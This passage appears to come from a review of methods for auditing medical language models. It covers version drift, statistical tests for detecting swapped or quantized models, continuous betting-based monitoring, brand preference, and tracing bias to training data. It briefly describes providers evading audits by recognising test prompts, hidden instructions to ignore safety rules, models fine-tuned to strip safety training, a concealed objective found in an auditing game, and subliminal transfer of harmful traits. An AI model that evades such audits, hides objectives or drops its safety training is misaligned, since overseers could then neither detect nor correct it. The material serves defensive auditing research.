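An audit describes one version of a model, run by one provider with particular settings. If any of these changes, the published gap between groups may no longer be accurate. Users may not notice the change, because the model's name often stays the same.

### How an audit result expires

Developers update models behind existing names. In their psychiatric audit, Flathers and colleagues requested most models by an alias or version identifier instead of a dated snapshot, and developers can switch some of these names to a new version without notice. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticised a review of language models in mental health care for overlooking this problem. The name "GPT-4" covered several snapshots during the period of the review, and accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between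 the March and June 2023 snapshots. In *Authors’ Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) agreed that one label can cover models that behave differently. They had recorded versions and dates only where the original studies reported them.

A company may also run a model it didn't develop. Anyone with enough computing power can host an open-weight model, and hosts often save money through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This slightly changes the probability of every token. If the probability of recommending a drug falls from 51% to 49%, the change is trivial at a temperature of 1 but reverses the answer at a temperature of zero. A reseller can send some or all requests to a cheaper model. Providers can also change the temperature or add hidden instructions.

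Flathers and colleagues cite a study showing that a model's depression treatment recommendations can shift without notice even when its weights and prompt stay the same. They mention the study only in passing and give no cause, but sampling settings or the software that runs the model could explain the shift.

Drift is easy to confuse with ordinary variation between repeated answers. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put the same 12 scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. But in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, repeated treatment recommendations for cancer differed from the model's first answer 12.8% to 30.2% of the time, depending on the model. If the thyroid chatbots were as variable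 as the least stable of these models, four or more changes in 12 cases would occur about half the time without any update, and seven or more about 4% of the time. Gemini had therefore probably changed, but ChatGPT's four different answers are weak evidence that it had.

An auditor has to measure this background variation at the time of the audit. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* ran each case only once, in February 2026. Its researchers decided not to add repeats months later because they could not have told drift from random variation. Drift may be small over short periods. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* found no significant change in the accuracy of five chatbots over seven days, although individual answers could still have changed.

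### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether an API returns the same distribution of answers as a reference model. The reference can be a copy of the published weights on the auditor's own computer, or the same API at an earlier date. The auditor collects answers from both sources to the same prompts, with the same settings, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

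MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference, z and z′ are two answers from the API, and E means the average over all such pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. If both sources have the same distribution, two answers from different sources are as similar on average as two from the same source, and the MMD is zero. The estimate still varies around zero in that case because the auditor has only a sample of answers.

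The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. In this invented example, it counts matching words and divides by three:

| Reference | API |
|---|---|
| take sertraline daily | try sertraline first |
| take sertraline daily | try sertraline first |
| take fluoxetine daily | try therapy first |

The three pairs of reference answers have similarities of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, which average 0.78. The API's answers have the same average. Of the nine pairs that combine one answer from each source, four share the word "sertraline" and the other five share no words, so the average similarity across the nine is 0.15. The MMD is 0.78 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.15 = 1.26.

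A permutation test, like the one in Rauba and colleagues' method for whole answers, checks whether this could be chance. The six answers can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and the real grouping gives the largest MMD of the ten, so the p-value is 0.10. Three answers per source can't produce a lower p-value, so a real audit needs more answers.

The simulations used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source. The test had a median power of 77.4% across four changes to a full-precision model: three levels of reduced precision and a watermark, which alters word choices so that software can recognise the text. Power was much lower for 16-bit precision, the mildest change. The test also usually detected fine-tuning, or further training, after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples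 were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. An update for one purpose can therefore alter answers to unrelated questions.

The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each a Llama model offered by one provider. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as genuine and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. They tested each endpoint on up to three sets of 20 to 25 prompts, and eleven endpoints failed on at least one set. These were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than $1.

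A failed test does not identify the cause. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied than the reference's, so a lower temperature could have contributed to the difference even if no other model was substituted. Passing does not prove that the model is unmodified, either. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company disclosed that it used quantization. The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

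The Hamming kernel is also sensitive to trivial formatting, because adding one character at the start of an answer shifts every later character out of position. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found a provider that left out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model. The MMD test flagged the provider in every trial, but in 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space.

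### When a provider can recognise the audit

Ten identical requests to continue the same Wikipedia fragment look different from ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider could recognise them, send them to the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test to make this harder by sending each prompt to the API only once and taking the prompts from real conversations.

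For each prompt, the auditor also generates many answers, say 100, with a trusted local copy of the model. The local copy then scores every answer by how predictable its tokens were. A token ranks 1 if the local model considered it the most likely next token, 2 if it was the second most likely, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The API's answer then gets a position among the m local answers:

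r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 83 of 100 local answers score lower and none score the same, r is 0.83. When the API runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts, a different model tends to produce too many values in some part of that range. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread:

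ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give an ω² of 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the API's answers are consistently less predictable than most of the local ones.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent a fraction of requests to a quantized copy of the model. They allowed each of the two tests 100 API requests and averaged its power over fractions from 0 to 100%.

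| Quantized copy | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |

The test's average power against the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral was 4.9%, about the same as its 5% false alarm rate, so it failed to detect them. The rank-based test did much better against hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, with an average power of 86% to 90%, compared with 75% to 82% for the MMD test. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the MMD test, which used 100 answers instead of the 250 in its own simulations. The rank-based test also needed 10,000 local answers per audit.

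The method's advantage over a dishonest provider is plausible but not fully tested, because Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knew the method and rerouted the prompts most likely to reveal a substitution. It also requires the model's weights, so auditors cannot use it to check a reseller of GPT or Claude.

For those models, the developer's official API can serve as the reference. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask for numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge and keep the questions to which the official model gives a stable answer, even a wrong one. A different model is unlikely to repeat the same mistakes. At seven of 28 reseller endpoints, answers differed from the official ones more often than the official model's own answers varied when it was asked again. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, and two of the seven were close to the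 threshold. In one of the clearer cases, an endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 gave different answers to 47.9% of the questions, compared with 4.3% when the official model was asked again. The most expensive model to check, GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67 per audit once the questions were ready.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a reseller had to divert 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model before the method caught it 95% of the time. For substitutes of similar quality, the range was 22% to 55%.

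Fang and colleagues also ran Model Equality Testing on genuine models with altered role instructions, altered temperatures and added documents. It raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials, while their own method raised none. Those 29 alarms are false if the auditor is checking whether a reseller swapped the model. But an auditor of medical advice may want them, because added text can change how a model treats different groups, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. A test that ignores such changes can confirm the model's identity but is little help in judging whether an earlier audit still applies.

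### Checking after every answer

A hospital might want to monitor a model continuously and stop as soon as the evidence of a change is strong. Ordinary tests assume that the number of answers is fixed in advance, so checking repeatedly raises their false alarm rate. An auditor who collects answers in ten equal batches, and after each batch runs a 5% test on all the answers so far, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

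Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a test based on betting. The original model and the current one answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before seeing each new pair of scores, a small neural network places a bet on how they will differ, based on the earlier pairs. The wealth is then multiplied by

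S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b is the original model's score, b′ is the current model's score, φ is the network's bet and ε is the tolerance. The auditor declares a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate. If the model has not changed, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the auditor looks.

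Suppose the score is 1 if the answer recommends a drug and 0 if not, and the tolerance is zero. A fixed bet sets φ to 0.2 for a recommendation and −0.2 otherwise. Wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when only the original model recommends the drug, by 0.6 when only the current one does, and by 1 when they agree. After 17 disagreements of the first kind and 5 of the second, wealth is 1.4¹⁷ × 0.6⁵ = 23.7. The auditor can then stop and report that the model now recommends the drug less often.

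The tolerance ε allows for harmless changes. If the auditor caps bets at 0.2, the distance the test compares with ε is 0.4 times the change in the recommendation rate, so setting ε to 0.02 tolerates a change of up to 5 percentage points. This setting also reduces the bettor's wealth by about 2% with every pair of answers, so larger changes take longer to detect. Choosing ε is a clinical judgement, like choosing the margin in an equivalence test.

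Richter and colleagues tested the method, with its tolerance set to zero, on three open-weight models that they had fine-tuned to remove their safety training. Using up to 2,000 prompts, they detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. An outside auditor can save the original model's answers in advance, in case the developer later withdraws the model.

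### A changed model and changed drug recommendations

In the small MMD example, the two sources' sentences were very different, but each source recommended sertraline in two of three answers. An auditor who correctly found that the text had changed could wrongly conclude that the drug's recommendation rate had changed too. A test of the whole text may also miss a real change in recommendations, because replacing one drug's name with another changes only a few characters in an answer of several paragraphs.

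The same mathematics can test the recommendations directly. If k is 1 when both answers recommend the drug and 0 otherwise, the MMD for one prompt becomes

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

where p and q are the two sources' recommendation rates. The auditor has chosen to ignore everything else in the answers. On a set of programming problems, Gao, Liang and Guestrin found only a moderate relationship between the MMD of the full text and the difference in the share of correct solutions (R² = 0.39), so a large change in text is an unreliable guide to a change in the behaviour that matters.

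A change in the gap between patient groups is harder to detect than a change in the text. Suppose an auditor repeats the invented audit with the same 2,000 vignettes and one run per version. If the model's true differences between vignettes stay the same apart from a uniform shift, the change in the gap has a standard error of

√(2 × 2 × 0.15 / 2,000) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

The smallest change the auditor could detect with 80% power is about 5 points. If the gap was 4 points in the original audit and 2 points in the repeat, only the first would be statistically significant, but the 2-point decrease could easily be due to chance. The auditor has to test the decrease itself rather than infer a change because one gap was significant and the other was not.

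A sensible routine is to run a quick equality test regularly and repeat the full audit when it finds a difference. The full audit should also run on a fixed schedule, because the quick test can miss a small change that affects a few borderline decisions. To monitor the gap continuously, an auditor could use the betting test, scoring each counterfactual pair 1 if the model recommends the drug only to the group B patient, 0 if only to the group A patient, and 0.5 if it treats them alike. Scoring single answers would detect a change in the overall rate but could miss equal and opposite changes in the two groups.

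### What to record

A later auditor can separate these possibilities only if the original auditor kept enough information.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The model name requested, the name returned with each answer, and any system fingerprint (a code for the provider's configuration) | An alias can point to a new version |
| The provider, the time of each request and the routing settings | The same model can behave differently on another service |
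| Temperature, reasoning setting, length limit and other settings, including defaults | Defaults can change |
| Every prompt in full, including system instructions | Small changes in wording can change answers |
| Every raw answer, including errors and incomplete replies | Others can recode the answers or use them as a reference |
| Repeated answers from the same period | They show how much the model varied without an update |
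| The judge's version and instructions, and the analysis code | A change in the judge can look like a change in the model |

Flathers and colleagues recorded the returned model names and fingerprints where available, along with each answer's text, length and reason for stopping. Fang and colleagues bought access to their reference models through a marketplace that can forward requests to several companies, so they fixed the provider and turned off automatic rerouting. If the judge that codes the answers has changed since the original audit, the auditor should have the new judge recode the old answers before comparing rates.

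Vendors can change a commercial model even when researchers record exactly which version they tested. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* reports exact version names and access dates for six models and pins those versions in its published code, but it still lists changes by the vendor as a limitation. Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can exactly reproduce the answers they collected, because they used default settings and many of the models had no fixed version. They plan to publish all the answers, which would give later auditors a baseline even after developers withdraw the models.

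## Comparing outputs with the training text

An auditor can show that a model favours one brand, drug or group of patients without knowing why. Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending the same face cream. The training text may mention that brand more often than its rivals, or the people who rated answers during fine-tuning may have preferred familiar names. The company's system prompt may favour the brand, a web search may have returned pages that praise it, or the manufacturer may have paid for the recommendation. Any of these causes can produce the same answers, so Flathers and colleagues could not explain the brand names in psychiatric advice. But each cause needs a different remedy. Removing advertisements from the training text, for example, would not remove a preference that came from the system prompt.

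### One real brand among nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave language models lists of ten skincare products with the same price, star rating, number of reviews and active ingredients. In each list, one product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. If the models had ignored the names, they would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in all 670 valid trials, in English and Chinese.

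A slightly higher rating was often enough to overcome this preference. In comparisons of two products, the invented brand won 6% of the time when the ratings were equal and 64% when its rating was slightly higher. Chu and Hou estimate that, on average, an advantage of 0.075 stars would make the two brands equally likely to win. Claude, however, chose the invented brand in only 22% of trials at the smallest rating advantage, and this share levelled off at about 43% as the advantage grew.

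Chu and Hou wrote the prompts themselves and sent them through APIs, so retrieved pages cannot explain the result, and a hidden system prompt or an advertisement is unlikely to. The preference is probably in the models' weights. Chu and Hou acknowledge that they did not separate the frequency of a brand's name from everything else the models had learned about the brand, such as its products and reputation.

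The models may also have avoided unknown names rather than preferred famous ones. Chu and Hou argue against this because such a small rating advantage overcame the preference, but it would overcome a mild distrust of unknown names just as easily. Their better evidence is that the preference was stronger for some real brands than for others. An invented brand with the smallest rating advantage beat Duracell batteries 67% of the time and Anker cables 43%.

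The Chinese results suggest that recognising the name was enough for the models to choose a brand. When asked in Chinese for their top five sunscreen brands, the models listed EltaMD in at most 20% of answers, yet they chose it every time over nine invented brands. A direct test of the effect of frequency would compare real brands that differ in how often they appear in the training text.

Adding a search step could reverse the outcome. Chu and Hou added one that ranked the ten products by how closely their descriptions matched the user's request, and the real brand came 8.5th on average. When the search step passed only the top five products to the models, the real brand was never included, so they never recommended it. When it passed all ten, they recommended the real brand every time. An auditor who tested only the five-product version might have concluded that the models had no preference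 for famous brands.

Payment is a more realistic possibility than it used to be. OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026, though it says it generates the answers independently of the advertisements. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the five explanations.

| Possible cause | Test from outside | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
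| Frequency in the training text | Compare real brands of different fame with identical specifications | The training text, and a model retrained without some of the mentions |
| Fine-tuning | Compare the finished model with the version before fine-tuning, if the developer released it | Fine-tuning examples and saved versions from each stage |
| System prompt | Ask the same question through the API and in the product | The system prompt |
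| Retrieved pages | Turn search off, or supply the same pages with every request | A log of the pages the model received |
| Paid placement | Compare a brand's rate before and after its contract starts, with rival brands as controls | Contracts and the rules for placing advertisements |

The last three causes usually act when a user asks a question, so an outsider can often change or remove them. The first two are built into the weights, and an outsider cannot easily separate them using only the finished model's answers. A company could also train a paid preference into a model, and from outside this would look like any other effect of fine-tuning.

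Similar answers from different companies' models do not show that shared training text is the cause. *StereoTales* (2026) found that models share many harmful stereotypes and attributes this to shared training text and similar alignment methods, but either could be responsible. Models could also learn the same stereotype from different texts written in the same society.

### Counting diseases near demographic words

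Researchers can test how well training text predicts outputs only when they have access to both. The Pile is an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, learned from it alone. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, used them to compare the text's associations between diseases and groups with the models' own:

1. Two physicians compiled keywords for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups.
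2. A program found each disease in The Pile and counted the demographic words within 50 to 250 tokens of it. The group with the most mentions ranked first for that disease.
3. The researchers put each disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". They measured how likely each model considered the resulting sentences and ranked the groups by their average scores.
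4. They compared the two rankings with each other, and with US prevalence figures for the 15 diseases that had usable data.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the text ranks five groups as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Indigenous, while the model ranks them as Black, White, Asian, Hispanic and Indigenous. Eight of the ten pairs of groups are in the same order in both rankings and two are reversed, so τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, even though the rankings disagree about the top group.

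Chen and colleagues state in their introduction that the models' associations align with the training text, The Pile, but their results support this only weakly. The top-ranked racial group in the text was a poor match for the top-ranked group in the models. Pacific Islanders ranked last in both, but the group just above them was Indigenous people for 86 diseases in The Pile and Hispanic people for almost all 89 in the models. The models' rankings usually correlated more strongly with The Pile than with real prevalence, especially for gender, but the match with the text was no closer for diseases it mentioned often. The correlation with real prevalence was near zero at every model size.

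The match may be poor partly because raw counts mostly reflect how common a word is. White was the top racial group in The Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases, so a model that always answered "White" would have matched the text for those 87 without learning anything about any disease. Some mentions of "white" had nothing to do with race. The researchers tried to exclude phrases such as "white blood cells", but the software was too slow for a collection of this size.

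The near-zero correlation with prevalence is also weaker evidence of inaccuracy than it seems, because prevalence is a rate within each group. In a hypothetical town of 6,000 White and 100 Indigenous people, a disease affects 8% of the White residents and 15% of the Indigenous ones. Prevalence is higher in the Indigenous group, but 480 patients are White and only 15 are Indigenous. A model that assigned a higher probability to "patients are usually White" would be right, yet its ranking would not match the ranking by prevalence. For gender, the prevalence data covered only men and women, so τ could only be 1 or −1 for each disease. An average over 15 such values has a margin of error of about 0.5.

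### Black patients in web text and in GPT-4's answers

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* repeated an earlier audit of GPT-4, and both found that models exaggerated the share of Black patients when they invented cases. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) looked for a source of the GPT-4 pattern. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text, so they used RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model. They counted racial terms within a 100-word window around mentions of the 18 diseases from the GPT-4 audit.

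| Group | Share of racial terms near diseases | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |

In RedPajama, terms for Black people appeared too often near the names of every disease except hepatitis B, relative to Black patients' actual share of cases. GPT-4 also overstated their share for several diseases, including high blood pressure and sarcoidosis, and by much more than the text did. But it overstated Hispanic patients' share of tuberculosis cases, although the text linked them to the disease too rarely. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model could connect a group with a disease through a third idea, such as poverty, a link that a count of nearby words would miss. GPT-4's real training text may also differ from RedPajama on this point.

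*Cross-Care* and *Seeds of Stereotypes* share several researchers but reached opposite results. *Cross-Care* found that White was the group mentioned most often with nearly every disease in The Pile, while *Seeds of Stereotypes* found that Black terms were the most common overall in RedPajama. The two papers used different collections, diseases and keyword lists. Keyword counts can also mislead because "black" and "white" can refer to colours, and writers may mention a patient's race more often when the patient is not White. An auditor could therefore find support for either result by choosing a different collection or keyword list.

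Counts from the training text are more useful for explaining a model's knowledge. In *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found that models were better at interpreting clinical jargon that appeared more often in public training collections. This relationship is simpler because a model can hardly learn what an abbreviation means if its training text doesn't contain it, but can learn to associate a group with a disease in many indirect ways.

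### Did ClinicalBERT invent its own bias?

ClinicalBERT is an older type of language model that fills in missing words. Its developers trained it on notes from MIMIC-III, the hospital database that Zhao and colleagues used to study overprescribing. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) took 98 sentences from those notes and varied the patient's race and gender. Soetan measured how this changed the probability of words such as "agitated", "refused" and "requested", then checked whether each word was more or less common in the notes of patients of the race being tested than in those of White patients.

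The model reversed the difference between patient groups found in the notes in 21 of 32 statistically significant findings, including 12 of 15 for Black patients. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. Soetan concludes that most of the bias came from the model and not from the data, and that rebalancing the training data would probably not be enough to remove it.

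The published tables list only 17 significant findings. One concerns White women, and 13 of the other 16 disagree with the rates in the paper. The general pattern therefore holds on a recount, but the counts seem to be very small. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of about 4.17 per 10,000 tokens, which is what a sample of 2,400 tokens would produce if "agitated" appeared once and "refused" three times. By the same reasoning, "agitated" appeared six times in 13,000 tokens from Black patients' notes. If these inferred totals are right, adding or removing one occurrence of a word would turn seven of the 13 disagreements into agreements. The paper is also inconsistent about "compliance", which is more common in Black patients' notes in one place and in White patients' notes in another.

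A second problem is that Soetan grouped the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's admissions table, which was not part of ClinicalBERT's training text. If a Black patient's note contains "refused" but never mentions race, it adds to the count for Black patients without training the model to associate "refused" with "Black". A larger sample would not fix this. A better comparison would count "refused" only where the note also states the patient's race, preferably in the same sentence and about the same person. Soetan acknowledges that the audit used overall word frequencies without considering context.

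ClinicalBERT's developers started with a version of BERT, a general model trained on books and Wikipedia, that other researchers had trained further on biomedical papers. An association missing from the hospital notes could have come from any of this earlier text. The audit shows that crude word rates in the final training documents do not predict the model's associations well, but it does not show that the model created those associations.

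An auditor could also run the same sentences through BERT and the biomedical version. If the bias was already there, the hospital notes did not cause it. If it appeared only after training on the notes, the earlier text alone could not explain it, and searching the notes would be worthwhile.

### Following a bias through training

Open developers make this comparison possible by publishing checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied OLMo 7B, which has public training text and public versions from before and after fine-tuning. They counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned each of 220 occupations, using up to 100,000 documents per occupation. They then had the models write over three million long-form responses about the same occupations.

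Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. The base model, the version before fine-tuning, followed the training text closely and exaggerated its imbalance. On average, occupations were 25 percentage points away from an even gender split in the text and 35 points away in the model's answers. Some of that increase may come from the method, because the researchers discarded answers that mentioned both genders but kept such sentences in the training text. After fine-tuning, the correlation with the training text was moderate to low, and the final version over-represented women in most occupations.

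Fine-tuning thus made the original text a much poorer guide to the answers. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, checked whether the fine-tuning text was a better guide. They asked the base version of OLMo 3 7B, and the version from each of three fine-tuning stages, for stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The last ratio would raise a rate of 50% to 76%.

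The examples used in the first stage do not explain the change. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and linked most of the 15 occupations more often with men. An auditor who had counted words in those examples would probably have predicted more male characters. Part of the jump after the base model may come from the prompts, because a base model cannot follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to continue. The differences between the three later stages are too uncertain to show a steady rise. Occupational stereotypes remained throughout, with carpenters far less likely than secretaries to be women.

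Fine-tuning seems to be the main cause of some tendencies. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never followed misleading cues in a prompt, such as cues to agree with the user. Alignment training made the internal pattern behind this behaviour three to five times stronger.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, reached a different conclusion about stereotypes. They tested more than 780 checkpoints with pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model's bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the rise in this score occurred during the first 7% of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model is trained on most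 of its text. Fine-tuning had little effect on the overall score.

The findings about fine-tuning are compatible because the studies measured different things. A model can still assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence after learning to write more stories about women. An auditor who measures sentence probabilities may miss a change that users see in ordinary answers.

Yahia and colleagues also used a better count than *Cross-Care* did. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

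PMI = log₂(observed frequency together / frequency expected by chance)

If "lazy" would appear near "Italy" 20 times by chance but appears there 80 times in the text, the pair's PMI is log₂ 4, or 2. A common word such as "white" doesn't score higher just because it is common. From early in training, the models tended to prefer stereotypes with higher PMI in their training text, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length.

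This correlation does not prove that the word pairs caused the bias. Yahia and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by comparing 25 models trained on different text. Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender scores closer to an even 50% on both of their tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A model trained on a 75–25 mixture of two collections had a higher bias score on one test (63.5%) than models trained on either collection alone (61.0% and 61.9%), so knowing which collections were used was not enough to predict the score.

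Models trained on the same text can also give different answers because of chance in training. Ten models that differed only in their random seed, which determines their starting weights and the order of their data, had overall scores within 4 points of one another on one test. But their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the range amounts to 14 pairs and may exaggerate how differently the models would treat people's appearance in general.

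### Searching for phrases and estimating influence

An auditor with access to the training text can also search it for particular passages. Infini-gram, a search engine, counts how often a phrase of any length appears in collections of trillions of tokens, and Chen and colleagues used it to check their own counts. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds long passages in it that appear word for word in the model's training text. If a model recommends an unusual dose, such a search may find the web page that contains it.

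A match between an output and a training document shows that the model could have learned the passage there, but doesn't prove that it did. Common phrases appear in thousands of documents, and an exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Searching works best for distinctive claims and for auditors who already suspect something. For example, in the blind auditing game described in the next section, searches of the training data helped teams uncover a concealed objective. But a small gap between two groups of patients may have no distinctive wording to search for.

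Influence functions address a different question: how would an answer change if one training document had counted slightly more? For a quantity f that the auditor cares about, the estimated effect of document z is

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's error on the document, and ∇L(z) describes how that error changes with each weight. H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights, which determines how far the extra emphasis would move them. ∇f converts that movement into a change in f. To study a gap between patient groups, an auditor could set f to the log-odds of a drug for the group B patient minus the log-odds for the group A patient, and average the results over many vignettes. A positive influence would mean the document widens a gap in favour of group B.

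Grosse, Bae and colleagues approximated this calculation for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). In larger models, the most influential documents often shared a theme with the question rather than words, so the method can find connections that counting words would not. But it needs the weights as well as the training text, and comparing every document with every vignette would take an enormous amount of computation. The formula also describes a small change in emphasis near the final weights, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if the developer removed a million documents and retrained the model. A group bias may depend on millions of documents that each have a tiny influence.

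Retraining without the suspected documents is the most convincing test. For a commercial model, this would usually cost far more than an audit, so researchers retrain small models instead and have to assume that large ones behave similarly. The test also requires several random seeds, because two training runs on the same text can produce different models.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

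Even an auditor who read every training document could miss the source of a tendency. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that did not fit a strict format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest, which contained no reference to owls that a reader or a search could find. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

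The researchers also passed on harmful behaviour this way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the data carried patterns specific to one model's weights rather than patterns that would affect any model. They also proved that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on one model's outputs cannot move the other model further from the first, whatever the outputs are about.

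To investigate such a case, an auditor needs to know which model wrote the training data and what that model was like. This matters in practice because developers often train models on text from earlier ones. For example, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* points out that the developers of Qwen2.5 used fine-tuned Qwen2 models to filter its pre-training data and write some of it. A Qwen2.5 base model may therefore already contain effects of an earlier model's fine-tuning, so comparing it with the finished Qwen2.5 could miss some of what fine-tuning contributed.

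### What auditors can see in 2026

Access to training data varies widely between models.

| Model | What an outside auditor can usually inspect |
|---|---|
| OLMo | Training text, fine-tuning examples, weights and checkpoints |
| Pythia | Training text, weights and checkpoints |
| ClinicalBERT | Weights, and the hospital notes after completing a course and signing a data use agreement |
| Most other open-weight models | Weights and a general description of the data |
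| Commercial models such as GPT and Claude | Answers and a general description of the data |

Even open collections can become harder to obtain. The Pile originally included Books3, a large set of pirated books, which its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a rights group. An auditor who wants to repeat *Cross-Care* on the same text may therefore face a copyright problem.

Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to disclose some information about their training data, but not the text itself. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's July 2025 template, the summary must cover the main public datasets, the most heavily used web domains (for most companies, the top 10% by amount of content) and information about text that other AI models generated.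 The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI since January 2026 to publish a high-level description of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information.

These summaries could help an auditor of brand recommendations find out whether a manufacturer's website was a major source. They would not show how often the training text praised the brand, which fine-tuning examples mentioned it, or what raters preferred. The auditor could not use them to calculate PMI, search for a phrase or estimate a document's influence.

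Regulators and courts can require access that independent researchers have no right to demand. The AI Act allows the Commission to request documents from developers and to evaluate models itself, with the help of independent experts. In copyright cases against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts have examined training data on secured computers under confidentiality rules.

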